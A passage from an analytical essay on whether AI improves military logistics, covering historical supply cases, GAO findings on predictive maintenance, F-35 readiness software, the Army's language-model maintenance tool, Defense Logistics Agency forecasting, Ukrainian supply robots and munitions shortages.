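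Over the next two years Russia increased its production of ammunition, bought millions of shells from North Korea and laid new railway track in the occupied south. These measures let it sustain a slow war of attrition near its railways, but they did not restore its ability to send an army a hundred miles into hostile territory, and it did not try to do so again in those years. The improvement in supply was not permanent, because Ukraine's middle-strike drones can now hit convoys at distances that were beyond HIMARS range in 2022.

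### Why the famous successes mislead

People remember improvements in military support mostly when a victory followed. Armies studied the Prussian general staff because Prussia won in 1866 and 1870. If the French had managed their reservists better and won the opening battles of 1870, few people might study Moltke's railway timetables today.

Institutions' accounts of themselves can also favor their successes. *Spearhead of Logistics* (U.S. Army Center of Military History, 1994), the US Army's official history of its transport branch, presents itself as an account of how transporters "have prevailed" against shortages, enemies and hostile environments. Roland and Shiman describe DARPA directors parading the agency's successes before Congress while failures disappeared into a "silent graveyard". They suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. Suppose that 15 of 100 support projects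 each improve some task by 20% and the other 85 do nothing. The average gain is then 3%, but anyone who reads only about the successes will expect 20%.

DART came at the end of a decade in which DARPA spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, which had promised three showcase applications. DARPA cancelled two of them, an autonomous land vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, but the third, software for planning and analysis in naval headquarters, succeeded. The success of staff software where battlefield systems failed is a small piece of evidence for the support-first position. It is less relevant now, because the vehicle failed largely for lack of good computer vision, which has since improved enormously.

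Well-known failures are a biased sample too. ECSS became famous because it wasted $1 billion and angered senators. A cheap project to save a supply office some time would have left almost no record, whether or not it worked. The cases can therefore show what is possible and why projects succeed or fail, but not how often they succeed.

### Size, delay and durability

| Case | Recorded effect | Time from first attempt to result | What rivals did |
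|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian staff and railways | About 460,000 men at the frontier in 18 days | 16 years, 1850 to 1866 | France copied the system from the 1870s |
| Larger convoys | Loss rates of 1.1% instead of 2.5% | Months | Germany turned to new weapons |
| Containers in Vietnam | One ship carried as much as about ten | 11 years, 1956 to 1967 | The enemy barely needed shipping, and commercial lines copied it |
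| DART | Faster planning, with no proven figure for savings | Weeks, after decades of research | Iraq had no time or need to copy it |
| ECSS | Almost none | No result after 8 years | Rivals had nothing to copy |
| Russia's recovery in 2022 | A new offensive about two weeks after the retreat from Kyiv | Weeks | Ukraine attacked depots and bridges |

The larger convoys lost fewer than half as many ships for each hundred that sailed, a much bigger effect than the 10% improvements in the earlier air campaign example. Both the convoys and Prussia's railways addressed the one thing that was limiting the whole force. Containers were at least as big a technical improvement, but new piers had already eased the shortage they relieved, and better shipping was not enough to outlast the enemy.

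The delay depended mostly on how many people had to change how they worked. A few scientists found the convoy effect, and the Admiralty could act on it by changing its sailing orders. ECSS required offices across the Air Force to give up their own systems and habits. This suggests that AI that helps a commander make better decisions with existing forces could help within months, while AI that first needs an organisation to merge its records could take a decade or fail.

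None of the advantages lasted more than a few decades, and the one that came from commercial technology was hardly exclusive. A short lead can still matter a great deal if a war happens during it, and a few years were enough for Prussia. A state that gains a lead in support but stays at peace while its rivals copy it may gain only lower costs.

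## Whether predictive maintenance puts more equipment into service

Maintenance is a good place to test claims about AI in support work, because armed forces already count how much of their equipment works. The Pentagon first told its services in 2002 to use data to anticipate breakdowns, so they have also had time to try. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) examined how far they had got, and its findings are the baseline for judging what has happened since.

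### From a sensor reading to a repair

GAO uses a truck tyre to explain three approaches to maintenance. In reactive maintenance, mechanics wait until the tyre bursts, which may also wreck the suspension. In preventive maintenance, they change it every 30,000 miles or three years whatever its condition, which wastes good tyres. In predictive maintenance, they try to change it shortly before it would fail. A single vehicle may need all three, since sensors and analysis cost money and some parts do little harm when they break.

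Predictive maintenance relies on sensors that measure changes caused by wear, such as in vibration or temperature, and their readings must reach a computer. In 2022 the Army had too few portable computers to download the data from its vehicles and aircraft, and some aircraft sensors stored their readings on obsolete memory cards. The Navy had gone from one reading an hour to one a second on its ships, but had limited bandwidth for sending them ashore.

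Software compares the new readings with those from parts that failed in the past, and estimates the chance that this part will fail within a set period, such as the next month. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software alerts the mechanics, who inspect the part and order a replacement. Supply rules normally require units to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one, because depots overhaul the old parts for reuse. A part that still works doesn't qualify, so the Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for their trials. After the repair, an inspection of the old part can show whether the alert was right, and engineers can use the result to improve the model.

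### What early warning does for availability

Availability is the share of time that equipment is fit for use:

availability = time up ÷ (time up + time down)

An aircraft that works for 30 days and is then out of action for 20 has an availability of 60%. If it spends 14 of those days waiting for a part and six under repair, halving the repair time saves only three days and raises availability to 64%.

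| Hypothetical change | Days up | Days waiting for the part | Days under repair | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 14 | 6 | 60% |
| Repair work takes half as long | 30 | 14 | 3 | 64% |
| Parts arrive in half the time | 30 | 7 | 6 | 70% |
| An alert comes 10 days before the failure | 30 | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| The part is ready, and mechanics fit it 5 days before the old one would fail | 25 | 0 | 6 | 81% |

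Early warning helps mainly because the aircraft can keep flying while the part is on its way, but only if the fault is safe to fly with for a while. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter once detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The alert may have saved the helicopter and the two people aboard, but it left no time to order a part in advance.

The warning also helps only if a replacement part is available to order. If a fleet shares a fixed stock of spares, ordering a part early for one aircraft may lengthen the wait for another.

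In a fleet of 100, the improvement from 60% to 64% puts four more aircraft into service. To reach the 66% assumed in the air campaign example, mechanics and suppliers would have to cut about four and a half days from the 20.

The mission-capable rate that air forces publish differs slightly from availability because it covers only aircraft in units' possession. If 20 of 100 aircraft are away at a depot and 48 of the other 80 work, the mission-capable rate is 60%, but only 48% of the whole fleet can fly. An air force could raise its rate by sending its worst aircraft to the depot, without having any more working aircraft.

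### Why most alerts can be false

Because failures are rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 parts are about to fail. A test that catches 90% of failing parts will flag nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy parts, it will produce about 50 false alerts, and only about 15% of all its alerts will be correct.

A mechanic who replaced every flagged part would use 59 spares to prevent nine failures, and one more to fix the failure that the test missed. Waiting for all ten parts to break would use ten spares. Inspecting each flagged part first would save most of the extra spares but take mechanics' time.

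Commercial operators seem to have largely solved this problem. According to GAO, one airline claims that more than 95% of its alerts are valid. To match that rate on the same 1,000 parts, the test could wrongly flag only about one healthy part in 2,100. An easier approach is to test mainly parts that are already worn. If half of 1,000 old parts were about to fail, the original test would give 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alerts would be right without better software.

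False alerts also reduce trust. When the Navy first demonstrated predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second demonstration on the same ship, after engineers had corrected the algorithms and coached the sailors, the crew acted on more of the alerts. Officials from all four services told GAO that overworked mechanics hesitate to replace something that hasn't broken yet. Their reluctance is reasonable if most alerts are false, but it also means a good model may have no effect for a while.

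### What the services reported in 2022

The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force were all testing predictive maintenance and reported some striking results. They had made more progress with aircraft than with ships or vehicles, but none had fully implemented it on any of the weapons GAO examined, and none regularly replaced parts because a failure was forecast.

| System | Reported savings | Reported effect on the equipment |
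|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopter | $215 million and 5,324 maintenance hours over six years | No figure |
| Amphibious Assault Vehicle | 69% fewer maintenance hours after 18 months | 32% less downtime and 6% more availability |
| F/A-18 fighter and its variants | $110 million on about 400 aircraft | About 80% fewer incidents in which the air supply or cabin pressure impaired a pilot |
| C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight aircraft in under two years | No figure |
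| B-1 bomber | $5 million on ten aircraft in two years | No figure |

Only the Marine Corps reported a change in availability, a 6% rise for its amphibious vehicles, along with a 32% fall in downtime. If the time between stoppages stayed the same, these figures imply that availability rose from about 82% to about 87%. Large cuts in downtime have only a modest effect on the availability of equipment that already works most of the time. If the vehicles had been available 60% of the time, the same cut would have raised that to 69%.

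The Marines' result may come as much from doing less maintenance as from predicting failures, because they also dropped routine checks that turned out to be redundant. The F/A-18 figure has a similar weakness, because comparing the years before and after the Navy introduced its software in 2019 can't isolate the software's effect. Incidents had climbed from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017, and by 2019 the Navy badly needed to bring them down by any means.

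Army officials told GAO they were confident that predictive maintenance helped their aircraft, but they lacked the measurements and historical data to show that it had improved readiness. The Navy had gone furthest in setting targets. It wanted to cut the share of F/A-18 maintenance that followed a breakdown from 40% in fiscal 2021 to 20% in fiscal 2025. This target measures the kind of work mechanics do, so the Navy could meet it without having more jets ready to fly.

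### Money saved and aircraft gained

Most of the dollar figures are "cost avoidance", an estimate of what a service would have spent without the method. Nobody gets this money back, and the estimate depends on guesses about failures that never happened.

The dollar savings reported for the Black Hawk are a poor measure of readiness. The $215 million saved works out to about $40,000 for each of the 5,324 hours saved, so hardly any of it can have been mechanics' labour. Most of it must be the cost of parts and damage that the Army thinks it avoided. The hours saved come to fewer than 900 a year, less than half the working year of one full-time mechanic.

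The C-5 result is smaller still. Over two years, eight aircraft have 5,840 days between them. If each of the 84 hours of unscheduled work avoided would have grounded an aircraft for a whole day, availability would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. If each hour of work would have grounded an aircraft for only an hour, the gain would be 0.06 points.

Preventing a crash adds to the force more directly than speeding up a repair, because it can keep a helicopter in service for years, while finishing a repair three days early adds only three days. The Army credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious accidents, a category that covers deaths, destroyed aircraft and damage of $2 million or more. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that it helped their H-1 helicopters avoid 29 emergency landings. These may be the method's most valuable results, but they are also the hardest to prove.

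Saving maintenance hours makes more equipment available if mechanics spend those hours repairing other equipment, but the services' staffing rules can prevent this. The services calculate how many mechanics a unit needs from the hours it spends on maintenance, so a unit that saves time may lose mechanics. In 2018 an Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year, largely by adjusting the timing of jobs such as oil changes. The Army had to exempt the company temporarily from staff cuts so that it could work through its other repairs. The number of uniformed mechanics across the four services fell by about 29,000 between fiscal 2007 and 2021, according to Pentagon data.

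### The tanker that ran out of parts

The Air Force began using predictive maintenance on some parts of its KC-135 refuelling tanker in 2019. It deliberately chose parts that were in good supply, but three years later it had no replacements left for them.

GAO attributes the shortage to predicted demand for parts outpacing supply. Replacing parts before they fail brings demand forward. For example, if a fleet uses ten pumps a month, replacing each one when it fails, and mechanics start replacing them three months early, they need an extra 30 pumps during the changeover, even if every prediction is correct. After that, demand settles slightly above its old level, because each pump serves three months less. False alerts raise it further. Manufacturers can take anything from days to years to deliver more parts, so a successful trial can use up the stock of spares.

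Prediction can also reduce demand for parts, if the schedule had mechanics replacing them too often. Army officials say pilots often round up their flying hours to meet training requirements, which makes scheduled replacements come too soon. Sensors that record the real hours would correct this without any forecasting.

Civilian airlines also need parts to act on a prediction, but they can expect manufacturers to keep making them because thousands of customers depend on the fleet. Parts for old military aircraft may be obsolete. GAO reports one commercial estimate that prediction cut disruptions to operations by 30–50%, and trucking companies report 20% fewer roadside breakdowns. These figures come from the industry, but they make it hard to argue that the method doesn't work. The military seems to have more trouble acting on alerts than with the method.

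### What has changed since the audit

GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance in 2022. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine, and each now had an organisation in charge of it. Six of the seven still open concerned metrics or monitoring, according to GAO. The Navy had adopted metrics and built a dashboard to track them. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had not shown that they had done either.

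"Open" means that GAO has not confirmed a fix, and the services may have made progress that they didn't report. But the Army did not expect its first full predictive maintenance programmes until fiscal 2027. The services had therefore assigned responsibility for predictive maintenance well before most of them could say what it achieved.

The Air Force has also been trying remedies other than predictive maintenance. In September 2026 it began a campaign to get more B-1 and B-52 bombers ready, mainly by speeding up parts deliveries and depot work (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). In 2022 it had reported savings from predictive maintenance on aircraft including the B-1, but a shortage of spares was already limiting what the method could achieve. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force's New Sustainment Plan* describes a wider effort to copy the Navy's approach because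 readiness across the Air Force's aircraft has stayed "stubbornly low".

### The F-35's falling mission-capable rate

The F-35's mission-capable rate fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal 2021 and 2025, even though the aircraft should suit predictive maintenance. It has built-in systems that monitor its condition, and central software manages its maintenance and supplies.

The American F-35 fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800 over the same period. Applying the rates to those totals gives about 300 usable jets at the start and 350 at the end. The services therefore took delivery of about 350 more F-35s but had only about 50 more that could fly a mission. The estimates of usable jets are slightly too high because the rate leaves out jets at depots.

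The three versions of the F-35 rank differently depending on the measure. In fiscal 2025, the Air Force's F-35A could perform at least one mission 38.6% of the time, compared with roughly 54–64% for the Marine Corps and Navy versions, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. But the F-35A was fully mission capable, meaning it could perform all its missions, 28.5% of the time, nearly double the rate of the other two.

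Part of the decline has nothing to do with maintenance, so maintenance forecasts cannot reverse it. Air Force officials told GAO that they had accepted new jets that could not perform missions because their software was delayed. By the end of September 2025 Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with the latest computer hardware, and none of those that went to the American services was ready for combat, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

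The F-35 programme office traced the rest of the problem mainly to slow depot repairs and a lack of parts. *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the programme's head warned Congress that the services had for years put buying aircraft ahead of the spares and repair shops the aircraft would need. The programme also kept jets on the ground longer by carrying out several inspections one after another when it could have done them together.

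Better prediction could help with some of this. The office had underestimated how many spares the fleet would use, and maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although they had data they could have used to time their orders. The office's recovery plan includes better demand forecasts, but more than half of the $13.7 billion it wants to spend by 2031 would go on parts and repair materials. Lockheed Martin found that suppliers could meet demand for 95% of the parts it studied but lacked the capacity to do so for 48 parts. Some of these, such as the cockpit canopy, are among the main reasons that jets can't fly.

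The plan's target is a mission-capable rate of 80% by 2030. In a fleet of 800, that would provide about 290 more usable jets, at roughly $48 million each. The programme office expects the rate to fall before it rises. It also estimates that if the services provide only two-thirds of the money, the improvement will be about 14 percentage points smaller.

The F-35 has fought despite low rates, and senior Air Force officials praised its combat performance in the Middle East (Ceder 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). An air force can probably keep a few deployed squadrons flying by giving them priority for spares and mechanics, which leaves fewer for squadrons at home. It could not do this in a war that needed most of the fleet at once.

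### Software that grounded working jets

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) has managed the F-35's maintenance records, parts supply and mission planning since the jet entered service. It was supposed to make the aircraft easier to support, but GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that missing or inaccurate data sometimes led ALIS to ground jets that were ready to fly.

When software wrongly grounds a working aircraft, availability falls even though nothing has broken. If a squadron has 12 jets, eight of them fit to fly, and the software wrongly grounds one of the eight, the share available drops from 67% to 58%. Mechanics must then correct the record, which takes time they could have spent repairing the four broken jets.

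The system can also miss faults. When the F-35's combat systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. ALIS can't record these resets automatically and pilots often don't report them, according to DOT&E, so the aircraft looks more reliable in the records than it is. A model trained on those records would miss the same faults.

The Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) in 2020. The replacement was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a further $47.6 million order for it, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). ODIN is faster and easier to deploy, and should reduce its users' workload.

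The Pentagon took even longer to start measuring whether the software helped. In 2014 GAO asked for a way to measure ALIS's performance, and in 2020 it asked the Pentagon to track the effect on readiness. In April 2026 the Pentagon showed that it had a process for doing both with ODIN, including measures related to mission-capable rates. The results could eventually show whether better software puts more F-35s into service. They will be easier to interpret if the Pentagon can separate ODIN's effect from that of the billions of dollars it is spending on parts.

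Contracts have not always rewarded readiness. An audit found that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion by July 2025 despite the F-35's poor readiness (Stassis, 2025, *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s*). GAO found that the programme had paid bonuses for readiness below what the services required. A contractor that can earn bonuses without meeting those requirements has less reason to make sure its software improves availability.

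### The Army's AI-Assisted Maintenance pilot

AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), the language-model tool that the Army was piloting in October 2026, helps soldiers with routine checks and with equipment that has already gone wrong, but it doesn't yet predict failures.

Its developers first gave a publication to a language model and let soldiers ask questions. Colonel Cory Armstead, who helps run the programme, told Lawrence that this produced "a lot of hallucinations", or made-up answers. After several attempts, the developers had the model search the digitised manuals and draw its answers directly from them, which makes hallucinations less likely. It can still pick the wrong passage, or one for a different version of the vehicle. If it can't solve a problem, the soldier can contact a civilian expert by chat or video.

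By October, the developers had digitised 200 to 250 manuals, around 3% of a full set of about 7,500, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026). The manual for one version of the Abrams tank fills seven volumes. Many units are also short of devices to run the tool, and the Army is considering letting soldiers use an app on their own phones. It will keep training mechanics on paper manuals as a backup, which should limit the harm if an enemy cuts the network.

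About 4,000 users have given feedback on the tool, and most asked for it to cover more equipment or for changes to the procedures. Those requests suggest that soldiers find the tool worth having, but not that it gets vehicles back into service sooner.

Faster repair work alone would have a limited effect, as the 64% in the earlier example shows. Better diagnosis might achieve more. If mechanics order the wrong part one time in five, and each mistake adds 14 days of waiting, the mistakes lengthen the average stoppage by 2.8 days. Eliminating them would save almost as much time as halving the repair work. Supply clerks can also use AIAM to combine requests before they order, which could shorten the wait further.

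Armstead called forecasting repairs "the vision" for AIAM. Separately, as part of a new command network, the Army is working with companies to predict failures from sensor data and past performance. A language model could help by turning mechanics' notes into records of what failed and why.

The Army expects to extend AIAM to all its units over several years. In the meantime, it could compare units with and without the tool on how long vehicles stay out of service and how much of that time they spend waiting for parts.

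## Whether AI can keep forces supplied in a major war

Predicting a breakdown does little good if the spare part never reaches the mechanic. In a major war, the enemy would attack the routes, depots, ships and networks that supply depends on, which armed forces call contested logistics. DART, the planning tool used in the Gulf War, never faced such attacks.

### Five planning tasks

Suppose an army has to supply a base on a Pacific island. Its planners forecast how much fuel, food and ammunition the base will use. They decide how much to store there in advance, assign ships and aircraft to carry the rest, and choose the routes. When the enemy sinks a ship or closes a port, they have to plan again.

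Forecasting is a statistical problem, while the other four tasks are largely optimisation, which means finding the best plan within limits such as the space on each ship. Mathematicians and economists worked on such problems long before current AI. Tjalling Koopmans studied how to route Allied merchant ships during the Second World War, and George Dantzig devised a general method for solving them for the US Air Force in 1947.

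A small example shows why planners need a method. One fast ship and one slow ship must supply two islands:

| | North island | South island |
|---|---|---|
| Fast ship | 2 days | 3 days |
| Slow ship | 3 days | 8 days |

Suppose a fast ship and a slow ship must supply two islands, one to the north and one to the south. A planner who starts with the quickest trip sends the fast ship north, which takes two days. The slow ship then needs eight days to go south, for a total of ten days of sailing. Sending the fast ship south and the slow one north takes a total of six. With 20 ships and 20 islands, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them, but a method from the 1950s finds the best one on an ordinary computer in under a second. Real schedules are harder because ports have queues, cargoes differ and aircraft need tankers.

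These methods need good numbers to start from, and this is where newer AI can help most.

| Task | Established method | What newer AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Averages and trends in past orders | Machine learning can combine many causes, such as weather and maintenance schedules |
| Placing stocks | Optimisation | Better estimates of demand and delivery times |
| Assigning ships and aircraft | Optimisation | Language models can extract cargo details and restrictions from messages |
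| Choosing routes | Optimisation | Machine learning can estimate delays and the risk of attack |
| Replanning after losses | Running the optimisation again | Language models can read damage reports and write software for new problems |

### Forecasts at the Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys and distributes supplies for the American forces, manages about five million items. Four-fifths of them average no orders in a year, and 70% of the items it stocks take suppliers more than six months to deliver. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), an article on the agency's website, reports that assuming past demand will repeat is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the forecast DLA publishes. The article also reports that the agency plans adequately for about 60% of items, buys too much of 20% and too little of the other 20%.

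The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) had more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use by March 2025, according to *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025). Bella reports results for three projects.

| Project | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning forecasts for 50,000 items | 3.5% more accurate, with $102 million less over-forecasting | A simulation |
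| Army data on the use of parts for Bradley fighting vehicles | 8% more accurate for fast-moving items | Almost 80% of items did not improve |
| Machine-learning estimates of suppliers' delivery times | Expected to reduce the error by 32 days | Managers rejected some of the changes |

The Bradley project relied on better data rather than a better algorithm. Suppose soldiers use ten of a part every week, but the Army orders 130 from DLA once a quarter. DLA sees only large orders separated by long gaps, which look unpredictable. If it can also see the weekly use, it can tell when the next order is coming and hold less stock until then.

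The delivery-time model was trained on ten years of purchases. If units use ten of a part each week, a 32-day error in the delivery estimate leaves DLA with about 46 too many or too few. In March 2025 the agency used the model's predictions to change 165,000 delivery estimates. The project was DLA's first in machine learning to affect its business decisions, and Bella describes "countless late night phone calls" to persuade people to accept it.

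These gains are useful but modest. In a public competition that Bella holds up as an example for DLA, five teams beat a standard forecast of Walmart's sales by 20%. Shops generate far more data on their products than an army does on a part it orders once in several years. DLA has also tested its models against peacetime orders, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would predict wartime demand.

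### Stocks and ships for the Pacific

Forces arrive much faster where supplies are already stored. The Marine Corps Association's *The Role of Logistics in Deterrence* examines 52 crisis deployments, which took an average of 15 days to reach regions with people, infrastructure and stocks in place, and 49 days to reach regions without them. Stocks alone can't explain the whole difference, since the prepared regions also had working bases.

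The US Army's *How Army sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* says the Army is placing some of its stocks in the Philippines and Australia. It cannot store everything there. Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands its main supply organisation in the Pacific, says his staff use AI to "stock forward the right things" (Defense One, *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics*, 2026).

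The Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" called Manifest for the same region. A Marine planner now has to search several databases and copy stock levels and repair records into a spreadsheet, which can take days. Manifest, which planners can question in ordinary language, combines the records and compares alternative plans by cost, risk and effect on readiness. Marine headquarters in the Pacific wants to find out whether it can do this within hours, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026).

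Manifest's maker, Tagup, says the software cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30% in Marine medical logistics, "with no compromise to readiness". Even if these figures are right, they show only that the Marines maintained the same readiness for less money, which doesn't make the force stronger.

US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo around the world, used newer AI during the 2026 war against Iran. It placed data scientists in its operations centre, beside the staff, and told the data scientists to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, according to Vincent (2026), *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One read diplomatic cables and picked out anything that affected supply, such as restrictions on flying over a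 country. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, including how many were late, which had taken four or five people several hours.

The applications show how quickly a staff can now get software for a problem that arises during a war. Their task was much easier than that of ECSS, the Air Force's failed supply system, because each only had to answer particular questions. The examples from Transcom concern staff time and don't show whether cargo arrived sooner. Transcom could check whether late movements became less common, since its software already counts them.

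### Making supply harder to predict

An efficient supply system tends to use the same ports and roads at regular times, which helps an enemy decide where to attack. In September 2026, General Randall Reed, who commands Transcom, called this a "self-induced vulnerability" (Lawrence 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). He wants to move to "randomized push logistics", which means sending supplies before units ask for them and varying the routes.

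The benefit depends on the enemy. Suppose a truck convoy can take a direct road, with a round trip of 20 hours, or a longer road that takes 24. The enemy can ambush only one road at a time, and an ambush destroys 40% of the cargo. If the army can replace lost trucks, the deliveries over 240 hours would be:

| Choice of road | Full loads delivered with no enemy | Full loads delivered under ambush |
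|---|---|---|
| Always the direct road | 12 | 7.2 |
| Either road at random | 10.9 | 8.7 |

Varying the route reduces deliveries by 9% in peacetime but increases them by 21% under ambush. A peacetime audit would therefore make the system that works better in wartime look wasteful.

Choosing a road at random is easy, but it is hard to have fuel, drivers and unloading crews in the right places when the route keeps changing. Reed hopes AI can help with this. His proposal is still a plan, and the obstacles he listed include scarce data, flawed synthetic data and the need for computing power.

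### Supply by robot in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how new supply technology performs under attack. Trucks can bring supplies only part of the way, because drones can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Ground robots increasingly carry ammunition, food and water over the last stretch and bring wounded soldiers back. They completed 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 31,769 in November, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Units earn points for these missions that count towards new equipment, so they have a reason to report as many as possible, but specialists check the records.

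*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes one regiment that uses robots for up to 90% of its deliveries. In another unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots carried 30 tons in January 2025 and were carrying 300 tons a month by January 2026. The later figure is about ten tons a day, or one large truckload, which is enough to sustain troops in scattered positions but not to supply an armoured advance.

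The robots' main benefit is that fewer soldiers have to cross exposed ground. In one rescue, six robots were lost trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive. A 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff projected that robots could reduce losses in the units they supply by up to 30%. The robots don't last long, and one brigade reported losing two to five a day.

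AI has played only a small part in this so far. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people still drive most of the robots remotely, so using them doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. Bidochko quotes a manufacturer's estimate that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

Software may soon change that. In October 2026 a supply robot drove itself along 93% of a 20-kilometre route near Kharkiv, and its operator drove it the rest of the way, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). If robots needed help only 7% of the time, one person could in theory look after 14 of them, though fewer in practice because several might need help at once. Self-driving robots also depend less on the Starlink satellite links that Russia has been jamming.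 But another machine had to scan the route with lasers before the mission, and shelling can change a road after the scan.

Robots are also targets. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that this forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count since 2022 is only 3,213, so the larger figure may include robots that survived or count some robots more than once because several units claimed them.

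### When missiles or port space run out

Many people doubt that better planning can make much difference in a major war, because a force can do only as much as its scarcest input allows. For a hypothetical air campaign:

strikes per day = the smallest of the numbers that missiles, tankers and port deliveries each allow

| Hypothetical change | Missiles allow | Tankers allow | Port deliveries allow | Strikes per day |
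|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Better routing raises port deliveries by a fifth | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Missile supply rises by half | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Missile supply rises by half and routing improves | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Better routing software adds ten strikes a day once a force has enough missiles, but none while missile supply limits the number of strikes. Its value therefore depends on what else the force has bought.

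Missiles are a bottleneck for the United States. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran after buying an average of 86 a year for a decade, according to John (2026) in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*. The war used about 12 years of Tomahawk purchases. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that it also used about half of the American stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles.

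The United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. At that rate, the rest would have lasted another 25 to 47 days. Replacements take about three and a half years to arrive.

In May 2026 CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* judged that the United States still had enough munitions for the war with Iran but had opened a "window of vulnerability" in the western Pacific. The Pentagon has since moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. President Donald Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Park's *Munition Inventories* (November 2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

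Transport could be the next limit. More than 85% of American forces deploy from the United States and rely heavily on commercial infrastructure, according to the U.S. Army's *The End of Strategic Sanctuary*. In the Pacific, Gardner reports "constant demand" for the Army's boats and landing craft. He would like 30 to 100 autonomous vessels based from South Korea to Australia. Vessels now in trials carry four to eight containers each, so such a fleet could carry 120 to 800 containers at a time. By comparison, a single ship brought about 600 containers to Cam Ranh Bay in 1967.

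Smaller vessels can use more places, and the enemy must sink many of them. But American law requires a minimum crew, which limits commercial autonomous vessels to trials, and planning software can't remove that obstacle. Gardner wants the rules changed so that uncrewed vessels can enter ports.

### What better planning can still save

Planning can ease a bottleneck by making the scarce input go further. In the hypothetical air campaign, using a tenth fewer missiles per strike would raise the number of strikes from 40 a day to 44 without any new missiles. Larger convoys in the Atlantic similarly let the same number of escorts protect more ships. If better matching of weapons to targets had saved a tenth of the Tomahawks fired at Iran, the United States would have kept about 100, more than it buys in an average year. Nobody has shown that AI can save that many, but even a small saving matters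 more when the input is scarcer.

Planners can also reduce the risk of losing most of their supplies at once by dividing them among several depots. Suppose each depot has an independent 30% chance of being destroyed. An army that keeps everything in one depot has a 30% chance of losing it all. If it divides the stock equally among four depots, it still loses 30% on average, but the chance of losing everything falls below 1% and the chance of losing more than half is about 8%. Divided stocks are harder to manage, because one depot may run out of something that another has in surplus. Software that tracks the stock at every depot makes dispersal more practical.

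The remaining benefit is early warning, which matters when a replacement takes years. Shortages of major missiles are usually easy to see. Anyone could compare 86 Tomahawks a year with the number a war would need, but GAO found that no single Pentagon office was responsible for fixing the problem. AI could add more where a shortage is hidden among thousands of parts. Manifest contains data on more than 4 million suppliers and 16 million parts, so it might reveal that several vehicles depend on one small factory, though someone would still have to pay for a second source.

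### False records, cut networks and unfamiliar demand

An enemy can attack both supplies and the data that supply software uses. If a hacker changes a depot's recorded stock of fuel from 50 tons to 500, the software will send the next delivery elsewhere and the depot will run dry. Staff can catch a single false record fairly easily by checking the stock. Small changes to thousands of delivery estimates would be harder to notice, especially in an agency that already lets a model update 165,000 of them. Reed warned that manipulated algorithms could lead to "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

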